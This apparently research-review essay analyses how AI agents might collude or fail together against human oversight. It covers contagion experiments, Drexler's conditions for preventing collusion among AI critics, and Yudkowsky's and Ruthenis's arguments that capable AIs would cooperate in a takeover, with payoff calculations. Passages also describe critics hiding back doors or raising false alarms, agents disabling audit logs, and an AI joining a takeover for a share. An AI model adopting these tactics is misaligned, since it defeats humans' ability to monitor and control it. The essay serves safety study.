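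The defences took little effort. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and the warned agent often persuaded the infected one to drop the idea. Giving agents work to do also slowed the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their tasks and didn't pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where nothing spread by persuasion alone, and they found no sign of a very successful mind virus on the real site. They consider the risk real but limited for now. That seems right for ideas that someone has thought to warn agents about, but a useful idea with a harmful side effect might be harder to describe in a warning.

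Messages can also carry an influence that no reader would notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a language model can associate a meaningless number with an unrelated concept. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small Qwen model and found, for example, that telling it to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then told the first of six agents to love such a number and had each agent talk to the next.

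The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Even so, the sixth agent named the lion about three times as often as an agent that hadn't taken part in any conversation. Part of this increase came simply from talking about numbers, but the chosen numbers still had a statistically clear effect on the sixth agent, compared with random ones, for three of the ten animals tested.

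The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by an average of one percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Openly telling the model to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. So hidden influence can pass from one agent to another, but this experiment did not come close to making a group of agents defect.

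Ordinary social pressure may be more powerful. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a 2026 study, found that groups of agents can settle into a misaligned position even though every member passes standard safety tests alone. A large enough minority that never changes its position can push the group past a tipping point, after which the other agents keep one another misaligned even when that minority has left. An agent in such a group may hold its position because it sees others holding it, without pursuing any joint plan.

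### Shared data and shared files

Two model families from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose each has a 10% chance of carrying a particular flaw. If the flaws arise independently, there is a 1% chance that both families have it. If half of each family's risk comes from data they share, that chance rises to about 5%. An attempt that requires the flaw in both families is then about five times as likely to find it there, even if the families have had no contact.

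Some kinds of cause carry across model families more easily than others. Weckbecker and colleagues say that hidden associations are specific to each model, so a number that one family associates with lions will probably not have that association in another. Plain language carries across more easily. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker misled one agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second that had seen neither the attack nor the original source. Models from three companies, each tested as the second agent, were almost always right when the first agent was honest, and wrong at least 94% of the time when an attacker had targeted the first agent. In a related test, adding a checker that knew the stored information might be unreliable cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

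These second agents believed a false report; they were not misaligned. The same question arises when agents share a code repository containing a misleading note, such as one saying that the security team has approved switching off the audit logs. Fifty agents might read the note and switch off the logs, each believing that the humans want this. Their actions would have a common cause and do real damage, but the agents' aims would not conflict with the humans' aims, so neither "collusion" nor "treacherous" would be the right word.

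A text can also change how agents behave more generally. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) found that a few narrow examples in a model's input can make it broadly misaligned. The blog post *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* adds that models readily continue behaviour they believe they began themselves, which makes their own memories and past code a likely source of trouble. If agents then copy the text into other files, the common cause has spread, and deleting the original no longer solves the problem. If they start to count on one another having read it, they are colluding.

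### Agents that would each wait for permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, correct it and shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a group.

One starting point is a model of a single agent that doesn't know whether humans would like the result of an action. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average. If the human will reliably block the action only when it would be bad, waiting is worth 6, so the agent waits.

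Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea internet cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. With the other system switched off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each system is corrigible alone. Together, they may both wait or both act, because each does better by matching the other. With these payoffs, a system should act without permission if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

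Each system here acts because it expects the other to act and wants to avoid being second. They are rivals and aren't cooperating, so they aren't colluding, even though humans lose control of both.

Agents that would each wait alone can prefer to act together even when they aren't rivals. Agrawal and colleagues also analyse two agents that receive the same payoff and face a human who sometimes makes mistakes. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each wait alone also wait together. If the actions affect each other, they may not. In one example, an agent waits as long as the value it expects from acting is between −0.5 and 0.5. It expects 0.4 from acting alone, so it waits. If acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15, the total rises to 0.55, and the agent prefers to act whenever the other does. The proof shows that such failures are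 possible, but not how common they would be or whether they get worse with more than two agents.

### Whether unplanned failure is less dangerous

A correlated failure may be much less dangerous than a conspiracy, because nobody chooses when it happens and nobody follows up. Anderson accepts that correlated failures are less risky than coordinated schemers, but argues that AI companies still underestimate these failures.

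Timing can make a conspiracy much more harmful than an unplanned failure. Suppose that on one day in 20, humans would be unable to recover from a mass failure. A failure on a random day has a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, while conspirators who can recognise the bad days can wait for one. On timing alone, it would take about 20 unplanned failures to do as much expected harm as one well-timed conspiracy. On average, 19 of those 20 would be recoverable, and each would give people a chance to find the flaw.

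But unplanned failures may not begin on random days. In Christiano's scenario, the crisis that sets off the failures also leaves people unable to respond. If half of all unplanned mass failures began on days when people couldn't respond, a given failure would have a 50% chance of being unrecoverable, and most of the conspirators' advantage would be gone. Unplanned failures might also be more frequent than planned ones, since they need neither shared aims nor secrecy.

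A stronger reason for comfort is that agents that share only a trigger have no reason to divide up the work or protect what they have gained. Taking control from humans would probably require both, since it would involve many steps and people would be fighting back. The mind-virus experiments offer some support for this lack of follow-up. Infected agents forgot their mission, and the message often became milder as it spread.

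However, some damage needs no follow-up. Anderson mentions agents throughout an AI company sabotaging work in ways that make later models less safe. A group that forms by accident may also change. Anderson expects agents with ambitious goals to recruit more helpers, because they are more likely to get stuck alone. Anderson also expects the groups that survive attempts to remove them to be the more persistent ones. This is speculative, and the agents in July 2026 had only the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

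In Christiano's version, a few influence-seeking systems could take advantage of a breakdown they did nothing to cause. An unplanned failure is therefore much less dangerous if no capable system would try to exploit it, but a mass failure alone would not show whether any would.

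## Drexler's case that collusion among AI services is fragile

Eric Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile if people arrange the systems sensibly, even when they are far more capable than humans. People decide, for example, which systems can exchange messages, what each remembers and what each is trained to do. Drexler traces the idea to a conversation around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it. He did so almost 30 years later, in a short section of a long report on what advanced AI might look like.

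### Services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind with its own goals. He starts from how people make and use AI today, with developers producing systems through research and the systems performing tasks for someone. In a talk of the same name, Drexler (2018) described these tasks, or services, as work done "in bounded time with bounded resources". As AI improves, services cover more of what people can do, including AI research. One service is developing new services, so the whole collection can be as general as any single agent. Drexler calls this collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It includes agents, such as self-driving cars, but they are products made for particular jobs.

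Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. Complete knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve a translation system, but the system would still only turn one piece of text into another and then stop. It could therefore be superhuman at its task without having any use for power.

Bostrom argues that a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's claims, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A very intelligent system can therefore have a small, short-lived goal for which gathering resources would be a waste of effort. But the means have to be limited as well as the goal. Minsky pointed out that an AI could pursue the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Unlike that goal, a service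 comes with a budget and a deadline, which limit the resources and time it can use.

Drexler also separates developing an AI from using it. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems, and a machine can do these two things at different times. Developers can train a model, freeze it, and then run it. A frozen model with no memory carries nothing over from one problem to the next, which matters later for collusion.

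The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), compares CAIS to the way people built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body. But he worried that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past cases to learn from and seem to need a general understanding of the world. He also thought agents might be easier to train than services, and that if they worked better, people would be under pressure to build them.

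Later developments have supported these doubts. A single language model can now translate, write code and draw up plans. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to reach than he had expected, and he thought people would probably develop them. But his argument about collusion doesn't depend on each system being narrow. He writes in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a broadly capable model could fill any of the roles.

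### Six conditions

The section on collusion is about oracles, Bostrom's term for AI systems that only answer questions. Drexler would like to ask superhuman oracles how to make AI safe. The usual objection is that nobody could trust the answers, and that using some oracles to check others wouldn't help because they would all collude. Drexler accepts for the sake of argument that each oracle may have an incentive to deceive. He assumes that people can build such oracles and control what information each one receives in training and in use.

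He then lists conditions that make collusion easier and contrasting conditions that make it harder. The 2019 report has five pairs. A version he published in 2022 adds a sixth, on communication. For each pair he gives an ordinary engineering reason to prefer the arrangement that disrupts collusion:

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Ordinary reason to prefer the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
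| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Sensitivity | Partial collusion is enough | One holdout can ruin it | Varied critics catch more errors |
| Diversity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information moves through a few limited channels | Components depend on one another less |
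| Repetition | Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | Fixed models give stable results |
| Common knowledge | All know the situation, and know that the others know it | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Each system gets only what its task requires |

A larger group makes collusion harder only if the collusion needs most of its members. Suppose each system is independently 60% likely to collude. If all of them must collude, the chance of success falls from 22% with three systems to 0.6% with ten. If any three are enough, it rises from 22% to 99%. A reader of the 2022 version made a similar point, that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter can more easily gather enough people for a coup from a large one. Drexler replied that defectors still make large human conspiracies harder, and that designers can deliberately make AI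 systems much more diverse than a group of courtiers. They can both be right, since a coup needs only some of the courtiers, while Drexler wants arrangements in which a single system can stop the collusion by refusing to take part.

**Diversity.** Similar systems are likely to want the same things, which makes a deal easy to find. Systems with opposed objectives need larger concessions to reach one. Suppose exposing a bad answer is worth 10 units to a critic. A deceptive proposer must then offer each critic more than 10 to keep quiet. With three critics, the deception must be worth more than 30 to cover all three offers, and the proposer also needs a way to deliver what it promises.

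AI systems that can't exchange messages can't agree on a plan, divide the gains or tell one another that circumstances have changed. Drexler also suggests denying them a shared clock, which would make it harder for them to act at the same moment.

Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives*, a 2015 essay on the website Arbital, shows why repeated decisions matter. Two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the interferer gets 1 and the thief loses 2. On a single day, each agent does better by stopping the other, so neither should steal. If the game continues, they can both steal and leave each other alone. An agent that breaks this arrangement gets 2 that day, one from its own theft and one from interfering, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the arrangement is worth more if the chance of another day is above 50%.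 A fixed model that forgets each case when it ends cannot reward or punish what another system did in an earlier one.

**Common knowledge.** Doubt can prevent collusion even when every system is willing. Suppose a proposer and three critics would each collude if at least 90% sure that the other three would. Each thinks that each of the others is 95% likely to go along. Each therefore puts the chance that all three will at only about 86%, so all four answer honestly.

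### One honest critic

Suppose a city asks for software to run its power grid, and an AI proposer writes a program with a hidden back door. Three different AI critics examine it. One comes from another company and specialises in finding security holes. Another runs the program on a simulated grid. The third has written a rival program and will win the contract if this one fails. The critics can't message each other or the proposer, and they don't remember earlier cases. A human engineer reads their objections, tests them, and rejects the program if any objection proves correct.

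Each critic might stay silent because it is colluding or because it missed the back door. If each independently stays silent 70% of the time, all three do so 34% of the time, and the engineer hears about the back door the other 66%. With ten such critics the figure is 97%, even though each critic alone would report the back door only 30% of the time.

The proposer can make this calculation too. With a 34% chance of getting away with it, deception is worthwhile only if the loss from exposure would be less than about half the gain from success. If exposure means that the city stops using the model, honesty may be the better policy even for a completely selfish proposer. The critics don't need to have the city's interests as a goal either, and the third needs only the goal of winning the contract. This is what Drexler means when he writes that trustworthiness can emerge from an arrangement of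 systems that nobody trusts individually.

But the engineer has to be able to tell real flaws from imagined ones. If each critic wrongly objects to a sound program 10% of the time, at least one of three critics will object to about 27% of sound programs, and at least one of ten will object to about 65%. Colluding critics could add false alarms on purpose until the engineer stopped paying attention. The calculation also assumes that each critic's silence is independent of the others', which may be wrong for models trained in similar ways.

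### What would refute the argument

Drexler is answering the claim that multiple superintelligent systems will always collude, however people arrange them. To refute it, he needs only one kind of arrangement in which they would not. Three copies of one model talking freely might well collude, but that doesn't refute him. An opponent would need something close to a theorem, covering every arrangement, or at least every one that people could build.

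Drexler gives reasons why collusion would be difficult, but he hasn't proved it, and nobody has superhuman oracles on which to test his reasons. He titles his section "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", and "readily" makes this a stronger claim than that a safe arrangement exists. Examples of unsafe arrangements count against the stronger claim if companies prefer to build those arrangements. When a reader objected in 2022 that people have to choose between approaches on the balance of evidence, Drexler agreed that such considerations matter. He added that people don't have to choose between guarding against collusion and trying to make each system trustworthy, because the two are complementary.

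Drexler supports his case by quoting Christiano's remark that "the implicit argument for the robustness of collusion makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Christiano added that he might be able to assess an explicit argument, but that nobody had yet given one.

Christiano took collusion seriously, and much of his essay describes ways around attempts to prevent it. If designers stop the two cookie thieves from making binding promises, the thieves can rely on repeated play. If they meet only once, they might communicate. If they can't communicate, each might predict the other's reasoning, or even simulate it. He was less worried about systems trained by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a case and makes a small change to the model that would have improved its score on that case. If a critic ignores a theft in the hope of a later favour, training gives it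 no credit for the favour and pushes it towards stopping the theft, which would have scored better in the same case.

Under idealised conditions, the model is mathematically guaranteed to do as well over all of training as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases, apart from a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of cases. If the shortfall grew with the square root of the number of cases, for example, it would be 100 points after 10,000 cases, or a hundredth of a point per case. A critic that regularly passed up easy points to help a proposer would fall further behind than the guarantee allows.

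Real neural networks don't meet the idealised conditions. Christiano allowed that training might produce a model with long-term goals, which might then collude to achieve them, though he saw little reason at the time to expect it. He also limited his argument to systems trained to choose good immediate actions. He broadly agreed that people shouldn't expect anything better than a compromise from combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals. Drexler quotes the remark without mentioning that it was limited to systems trained on immediate actions. The omission matters little for a case about oracles that answer one question at a time, but Christiano's doubts about collusion may not apply to agents that pursue projects for weeks.

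### Copies, connections and shared knowledge

Readers of the 2022 version challenged several of the conditions. Some objected that copies of the same model might have no reason to betray one another, and that nobody knew how to train this tendency out of them. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, because they will "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same deceptive answer to the same question. Designers should therefore often count them as a single source of information. In the power-grid example, three critics that always decide alike would expose the back door 30% of the time, the same as a single critic.

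Drexler's main answer is to use different systems for different roles, so that an auditor is not a copy of the system it audits. Where copies are unavoidable, designers can restrict what the copies tell one another. Designers can also save a copy's state partway through a task and rerun it from there many times with small changes. A deceptive system would then have to keep its lies consistent across hundreds of versions of the same conversation, without knowing what it had said in the others.

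Another objection was that companies make money by connecting models to the internet, where nobody can really control whom they communicate with. Drexler replied that this shows only that one of six safeguards may fail in some systems. That is true, but the safeguards are less independent than his list suggests. The agents in the July 2026 incident ran in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, 2026) but still found a message board they could share. Such a board gives forgetful models a memory, because an agent that starts today can read what others wrote yesterday, and that makes repeated dealings possible. It also lets every reader see what the other readers know. A single leak can therefore weaken the limits on communication, repetition and common knowledge at once.

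Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they share far more knowledge than Drexler's conditions seem to call for. He again replied that this affects one safeguard, and only for tasks that need such broadly trained models. A better reply is that collusion depends on information about the particular situation, and two models trained on the same text can still lack information about who will check their next answers. The shared text could still help them guess, especially if it describes how companies monitor their models.

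The most ambitious objection is that isolating AI systems from each other won't prevent collusion. A superintelligent oracle might work out from very little evidence that others like it exist, conclude that they are reasoning in the same way, and collude with them without communicating. Drexler answers that an oracle this clever would also work out that there are systems unlike it, including judges and competitors trained to oppose it, and would see that deception was risky. His answer works only if those systems would expose the deception. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they would, because he expects very capable systems with different aims to see that they can all gain by cooperating against humans.

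### From answers to agents

An oracle answers a question and stops, so if a critic spots a bad answer, people can discard it before anything happens. The agents of 2026 often work for hours or days, keep notes, and change files and accounts as they go, so data may already be gone by the time a critic spots a bad action.

Agents also meet the conditions that Drexler's table lists as favoring collusion much more easily. Even subagents, which return their results to a main agent, can sometimes message one another, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agents. In a team of sixteen agents, direct messaging allows 120 pairs to communicate, compared with 15 if every agent reports only to a leader. The agents may all run the same model, they interact repeatedly, and each can see from the shared task list what the others are doing.

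Companies have good reasons to work this way, since agents that can see one another's progress are less likely to duplicate or undo it. This counts against Drexler's claim that ordinary engineering already favours the conditions that disrupt collusion. The claim seems true of checking answers, where independent opinions are valuable, but much less true of carrying out a large project. In 2023 he called communication among models and lasting memory "strictly optional", and they still are, but many developers now choose both.

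Drexler's later work allows for agents but gives them a limited part in a larger organisation. In *The Open Agency Model*, AI models produce many plans, varied critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. By 2025 he was calling such an organisation an "agency architecture". *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, divides the work into four roles. If the task were to build a factory, for instance, several models would compete to propose designs and criticise one another's. Humans would choose a design, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents would then build it, each with its own task, schedule and budget. Other AI systems would check the spending, progress and legal compliance, and report to the humans, who could change the plan.

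AI Prospects reprints the argument about oracles with all six pairs of conditions, and adds that the "answers" it covers may include plans. That extension is reasonable for the proposing and choosing stages, because a plan is a document that critics can examine before anyone acts on it, much as they examined the grid software. A model that proposes plans also doesn't have to know which agents will carry them out, or whether people will use them at all.

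Drexler's argument is harder to apply to the building stage, because agents building a factory have to communicate, remember earlier work and respond to surprises. Here Drexler relies less on preventing collusion and more on giving each agent a bounded task and having outsiders watch. Bounded tasks should make acting together against humans less useful to the agents, but some important tasks are hard to bound. Keeping a company's computers secure, for example, has no natural end date and requires broad access.

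Readers of *The Open Agency Model* also asked whether an organisation that waits for human decisions could keep up with a hostile AI that doesn't. Drexler had argued in his 2018 talk that strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to choose among options, and that leaders wouldn't want to give up that power. One reader proposed letting an AI model of human preferences evaluate the plans instead. This would be much faster, but it would replace the human judge with another system that might collude. The same reader estimated that checking each decision against other models would take perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, which companies might pay for to run a power grid but not to do routine office work.

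Drexler doesn't expect everyone to adopt his architecture. He thinks careless or malicious people may build dangerous AI even if others know how to build AI safely, and he wants well-organised AI to help prepare defences before that happens. How well this works depends partly on how many powerful systems run outside such an organisation, with no honest critic in place.

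## The case that capable AIs would cooperate against humans

Drexler's arrangements work only if some capable system has a reason to expose the others. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems would have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Even if their goals had nothing in common, each could expect to get more from a deal with the others than humans would let it have.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

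In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences, all with different aims. He thinks the obvious stable outcome is that the 20 superintelligences cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

In his main example, humans ask one AI to design molecular machinery and a second to check the design, not knowing that the first wants to fill the universe with staples and the second wants paperclips. The humans hope that the checker will expose any trap, since it gains nothing from staples. But the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it can expect half a universe of paperclips for staying silent, far more than humans would offer for an honest report.

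Yudkowsky also offers a version that doesn't depend on the commitment, for readers who distrust it. The designer AI hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker AI can work out what the code would do, but the humans can't.

Later in 2022, Yudkowsky made the argument more general in a reply to Drexler. He saw a certain hubris in thinking that humans could stop 20 much smarter systems from cooperating when all of them would do better by it. In his view, the systems would not need any particular trick, because they would be better than humans at finding one.

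On this view, humans can't join the deal because each party has to predict whether the others will keep it, and humans can't model the AIs' reasoning the way the AIs can model one another's. Yudkowsky adds that humans who could predict AIs that well wouldn't need to play several off against each other, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to win an AI over as an ally. It is weaker against Drexler, whose human engineer only needs to test the objections the critics raise, not predict what the critics will do.

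Yudkowsky didn't claim that every possible set of 20 superintelligences would cooperate, and he could believe that fairly weak general AIs trained by current methods would fail to cooperate. But he asked how anyone could use such weak systems to stop somebody else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that these systems could do engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks to help people build defences before the stronger systems arrived. For weaker systems, then, the two disagree more about whether the systems could achieve enough in time than about whether people can prevent collusion.

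Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's whole list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that humans would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful misaligned AIs were already running. But he complains that Yudkowsky allows much more readily for clever strategies that future AIs might find than for what future researchers might find. Christiano also says that checking technical work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, which should help humans find code hidden in a design. However, most of the evidence for this comes from work that nobody had sabotaged, and a well-hidden flaw can be harder to find than to plant.

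### Programs that read one another

Some mathematics supports the idea that AIs could trust one another without courts or a shared history. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with the other or betray it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by betraying, so two players who choose independently both betray and get 1 point each.

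In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each hand in a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. One program cooperates if the other is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players hand it in, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But the two programs must match exactly. If even one variable's name differs, they betray each other, so AIs from different developers could hardly rely on this method.

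Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and betrays if it doesn't.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. The FairBots can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and they find it and cooperate. They don't have to share any code, and no program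 can exploit them as long as their proofs are sound.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could have gotten 5 by betraying it. PrudentBot, a program from the same paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would betray one that always betrays. It therefore cooperates with FairBot but betrays programs that always cooperate. Both programs would betray a human, even one who fully intended to cooperate, because they can't prove anything about a human brain.

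But FairBot would also defect against most of today's AIs, because it could not prove that they would cooperate. The proofs require each program to have the other's true code, a guarantee that this code is what will run, and enough time to find the proof. A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to use them to prove how the model will act in an open-ended situation. Its choice also depends on its instructions, its notes and some randomness. Companies guard their models' weights closely, and an AI that obtained another's weights could not be sure they were the ones in use. The mathematics shows that selfish programs can cooperate reliably if they can read each other's code, but real AIs may never be able to read each other this well.

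In Yudkowsky's version, each AI considers a range of programs that the other might be running and cooperates, without needing proof, if the other seems likely enough to cooperate. Suppose each player in the game above cooperates exactly when it predicts that the other will, and each prediction is right with probability a. Cooperating is then worth 3a on average and betraying is worth 5 − 4a, so cooperating is better when a is above about 71%.

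An accuracy of 71% is much easier to reach than proof, but that also makes it easier for humans to take part. If humans could predict an AI's choices that accurately and respond in the same way, the AI would do better by cooperating with them. But they would have to predict whether the AI would join a takeover attempt, a choice they have never been able to observe.

AIs might also predict one another without reading each other's code. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argues that reasoners should become more alike as they improve, because each bad reasoner goes wrong in its own way. A superintelligence could therefore predict other superintelligences by examining its own thinking. If it decided to honour a deal that nobody had discussed, it could conclude that the others would too.

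However, AIs that think alike don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic had AI agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and let them communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which badly hurt their scores. These agents were far from superintelligent, but their similarity led them to make the same mistake instead of cooperating.

### Ruthenis's simpler case

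Ruthenis finds the arguments from code and decision theory plausible but unnecessary, because powerful groups that hate each other often cooperate to exploit weaker people without reading anyone's code. A country's oligarchs, for example, can fear one another and still exploit the same population. Ruthenis argues that the powerful can communicate with one another much more easily than with the weak, and more easily than the weak can among themselves. This gives the powerful more chances to defend their interests in the bargaining, so the outcome gradually shifts in their favour.

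Ruthenis tells a story about a tribe that two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But before the nation's diplomats next meet the tribe, they meet their rivals many times about trade and borders. They hint at the offer to gain an advantage in some other argument, and the rivals begin to suspect a trap. Eventually the rivals make a better counter-offer, and the two nations divide the territory. The nations had no loyalty to each other at the start, and the tribe lost because it took no part in their talks.

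AIs could have a much larger advantage of this kind. If two AIs send one message a second between them and a human negotiator replies once an hour, the AIs exchange 3,600 messages between one human reply and the next.

A reader objected that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that some peoples did much better than others depending on which power they sided with. The Cherokee, for instance, fared better than the Pequot. Ruthenis responded by asking how often the colonised had ended up better off. The history weakens the claim that rivals tend to cooperate against the weak, but it gives humans little reason for optimism, because many peoples lost their land even where the colonisers were at war with each other.

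Ruthenis's argument also depends on humans letting AIs talk to each other more than to humans. Drexler would prevent this, but developers of agent teams are doing the opposite. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that these developers train AIs to coordinate efficiently on coding projects too large for one agent. The post argues that it would be unnatural to expect those AIs to cooperate with humans but not with one another.

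### What two AIs have to gain

Readers of Drexler's 2022 version debated at length whether misaligned AIs with unrelated aims could gain anything by cooperating. Some argued that if two AIs each want to rebuild the universe in their own way, only one can succeed, so they are in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is always the other's loss. Yudkowsky and others disagreed, and a small example shows why.

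Suppose having the whole universe to itself is worth 1 to an AI. Under human control, each of two AIs gets 0.05. If they attempt a takeover together, they succeed with probability 0.8, and a coin toss then decides which of them rules. If they fail, humans switch both off. For simplicity, humans get whatever value the AIs don't.

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
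| Takeover succeeds, first AI rules | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover succeeds, second AI rules | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takeover fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average result of an attempt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each AI gains 0.35 on average by joining, so the game between them isn't zero-sum. If an AI that wants paperclips can't have the universe, it doesn't care whether the universe contains staples or people. In a zero-sum game, it would dislike its rival's victory as much as it liked its own, so it would be indifferent between tossing the coin and letting humans switch both AIs off.

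The mistake is easy to make because the three parties do divide a fixed total, and every row of the table adds up to 1. But two of them can still gain at the expense of the third. The example doesn't show that those two must be the AIs. The reader who called the game zero-sum also argued that, if we know nothing more about the parties, an alliance between one AI and humans is just as likely as one between the AIs.

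Each AI's expected payoff from joining the alliance is half the probability that the takeover succeeds, so joining beats the 0.05 it would get under human control only if success is more than 10% likely. The cutoff is this low because these AIs have little to lose. If each got 0.25 under human control, success would have to be more than 50% likely.

An AI whose aims are easy to satisfy would also refuse. Suppose humans allow it 5% of the universe, and that is enough to achieve 90% of what it wants. Even if success gave it everything, the attempt would be worth only 80%, which is less than it gets by refusing. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about AIs that always want more.

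Giving two AIs exactly opposite aims would make the game between them zero-sum. Yudkowsky accepted that one AI might then turn against the other, but thought that giving them opposite aims would take far more control than current training provides. The reader who had called the game zero-sum thought it would be easy, since anyone can change a goal from maximizing paperclips to minimizing them. Developers can easily reverse the score they use in training, but the trained AI may not care about that score, and two AIs trained on opposite scores might still both want to avoid being switched off.

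### Betrayal after victory

A coin toss settles the matter only if the loser accepts the result. If the first AI is stronger, it may take everything once humans are out of the way. Suppose the second AI has only a 10% chance of winning that struggle. Its expected payoff from joining is then 0.08, and its partner's is 0.72. Joining is still slightly better for the second AI than the 0.05 it gets under human control. On these numbers, the threat of betrayal deters it only if its chance of winning afterwards is below about 6%. At 10%, the threat isn't enough to keep it loyal to humans, but it does mean that humans could win it over with any credible offer worth more than 0.08.

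Critics of Yudkowsky's view expect AIs to betray one another much earlier. They argue that an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would see every other ambitious AI as an enemy, including an updated version of itself whose goal developers have changed. An AI could expose a rival to gain humans' trust and remove a competitor. If one AI came close to winning, the others would have a reason to help humans stop it.

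In an example that supports this view, two AIs can each wait and grow stronger or attack the other. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one attacks, the attacker has a 51% chance and the victim has a 10% chance. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so two AIs that choose independently both attack.

But here a surprise attack adds only one percentage point, so AIs that can partly predict each other should be able to resist launching one. By the same calculation as before, waiting is better if each predicts the other correctly more than about 58% of the time. If a surprise attack won 90% of the time, the required accuracy would rise to about 73%. The critics' case is stronger when the AIs are harder to predict and a first strike is more valuable.

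Ruthenis suggests that AIs able to specify their own aims precisely could avoid a final struggle by building a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those aims and handing it all their resources. Humans couldn't join this agreement unless they could state their own values just as precisely and check that the successor had them. Any of the AIs could teach humans how, but it would gain nothing by adding another party to share with. The AIs would still have to trust one another while building the successor, since each would be tempted to tamper with it in its own favour.

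The AIs might also neither fight nor merge. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into helping one another, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another. That may be true of parties that can all hurt each other, but it is less clear why it should include humans once they can no longer hurt the AIs. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises this problem in response to the hope, expressed in a book, that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The AIs might restrain one another very well and still act towards humans like a government that nobody restrains.

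### Humans as partners

Humans can make offers too. In the coin-toss example, each AI expects 0.4 from a takeover. If humans credibly offer the second AI 0.41 to expose the plot, it should accept. Humans would then keep up to 0.59, instead of the 0.2 they expect if the attempt goes ahead.

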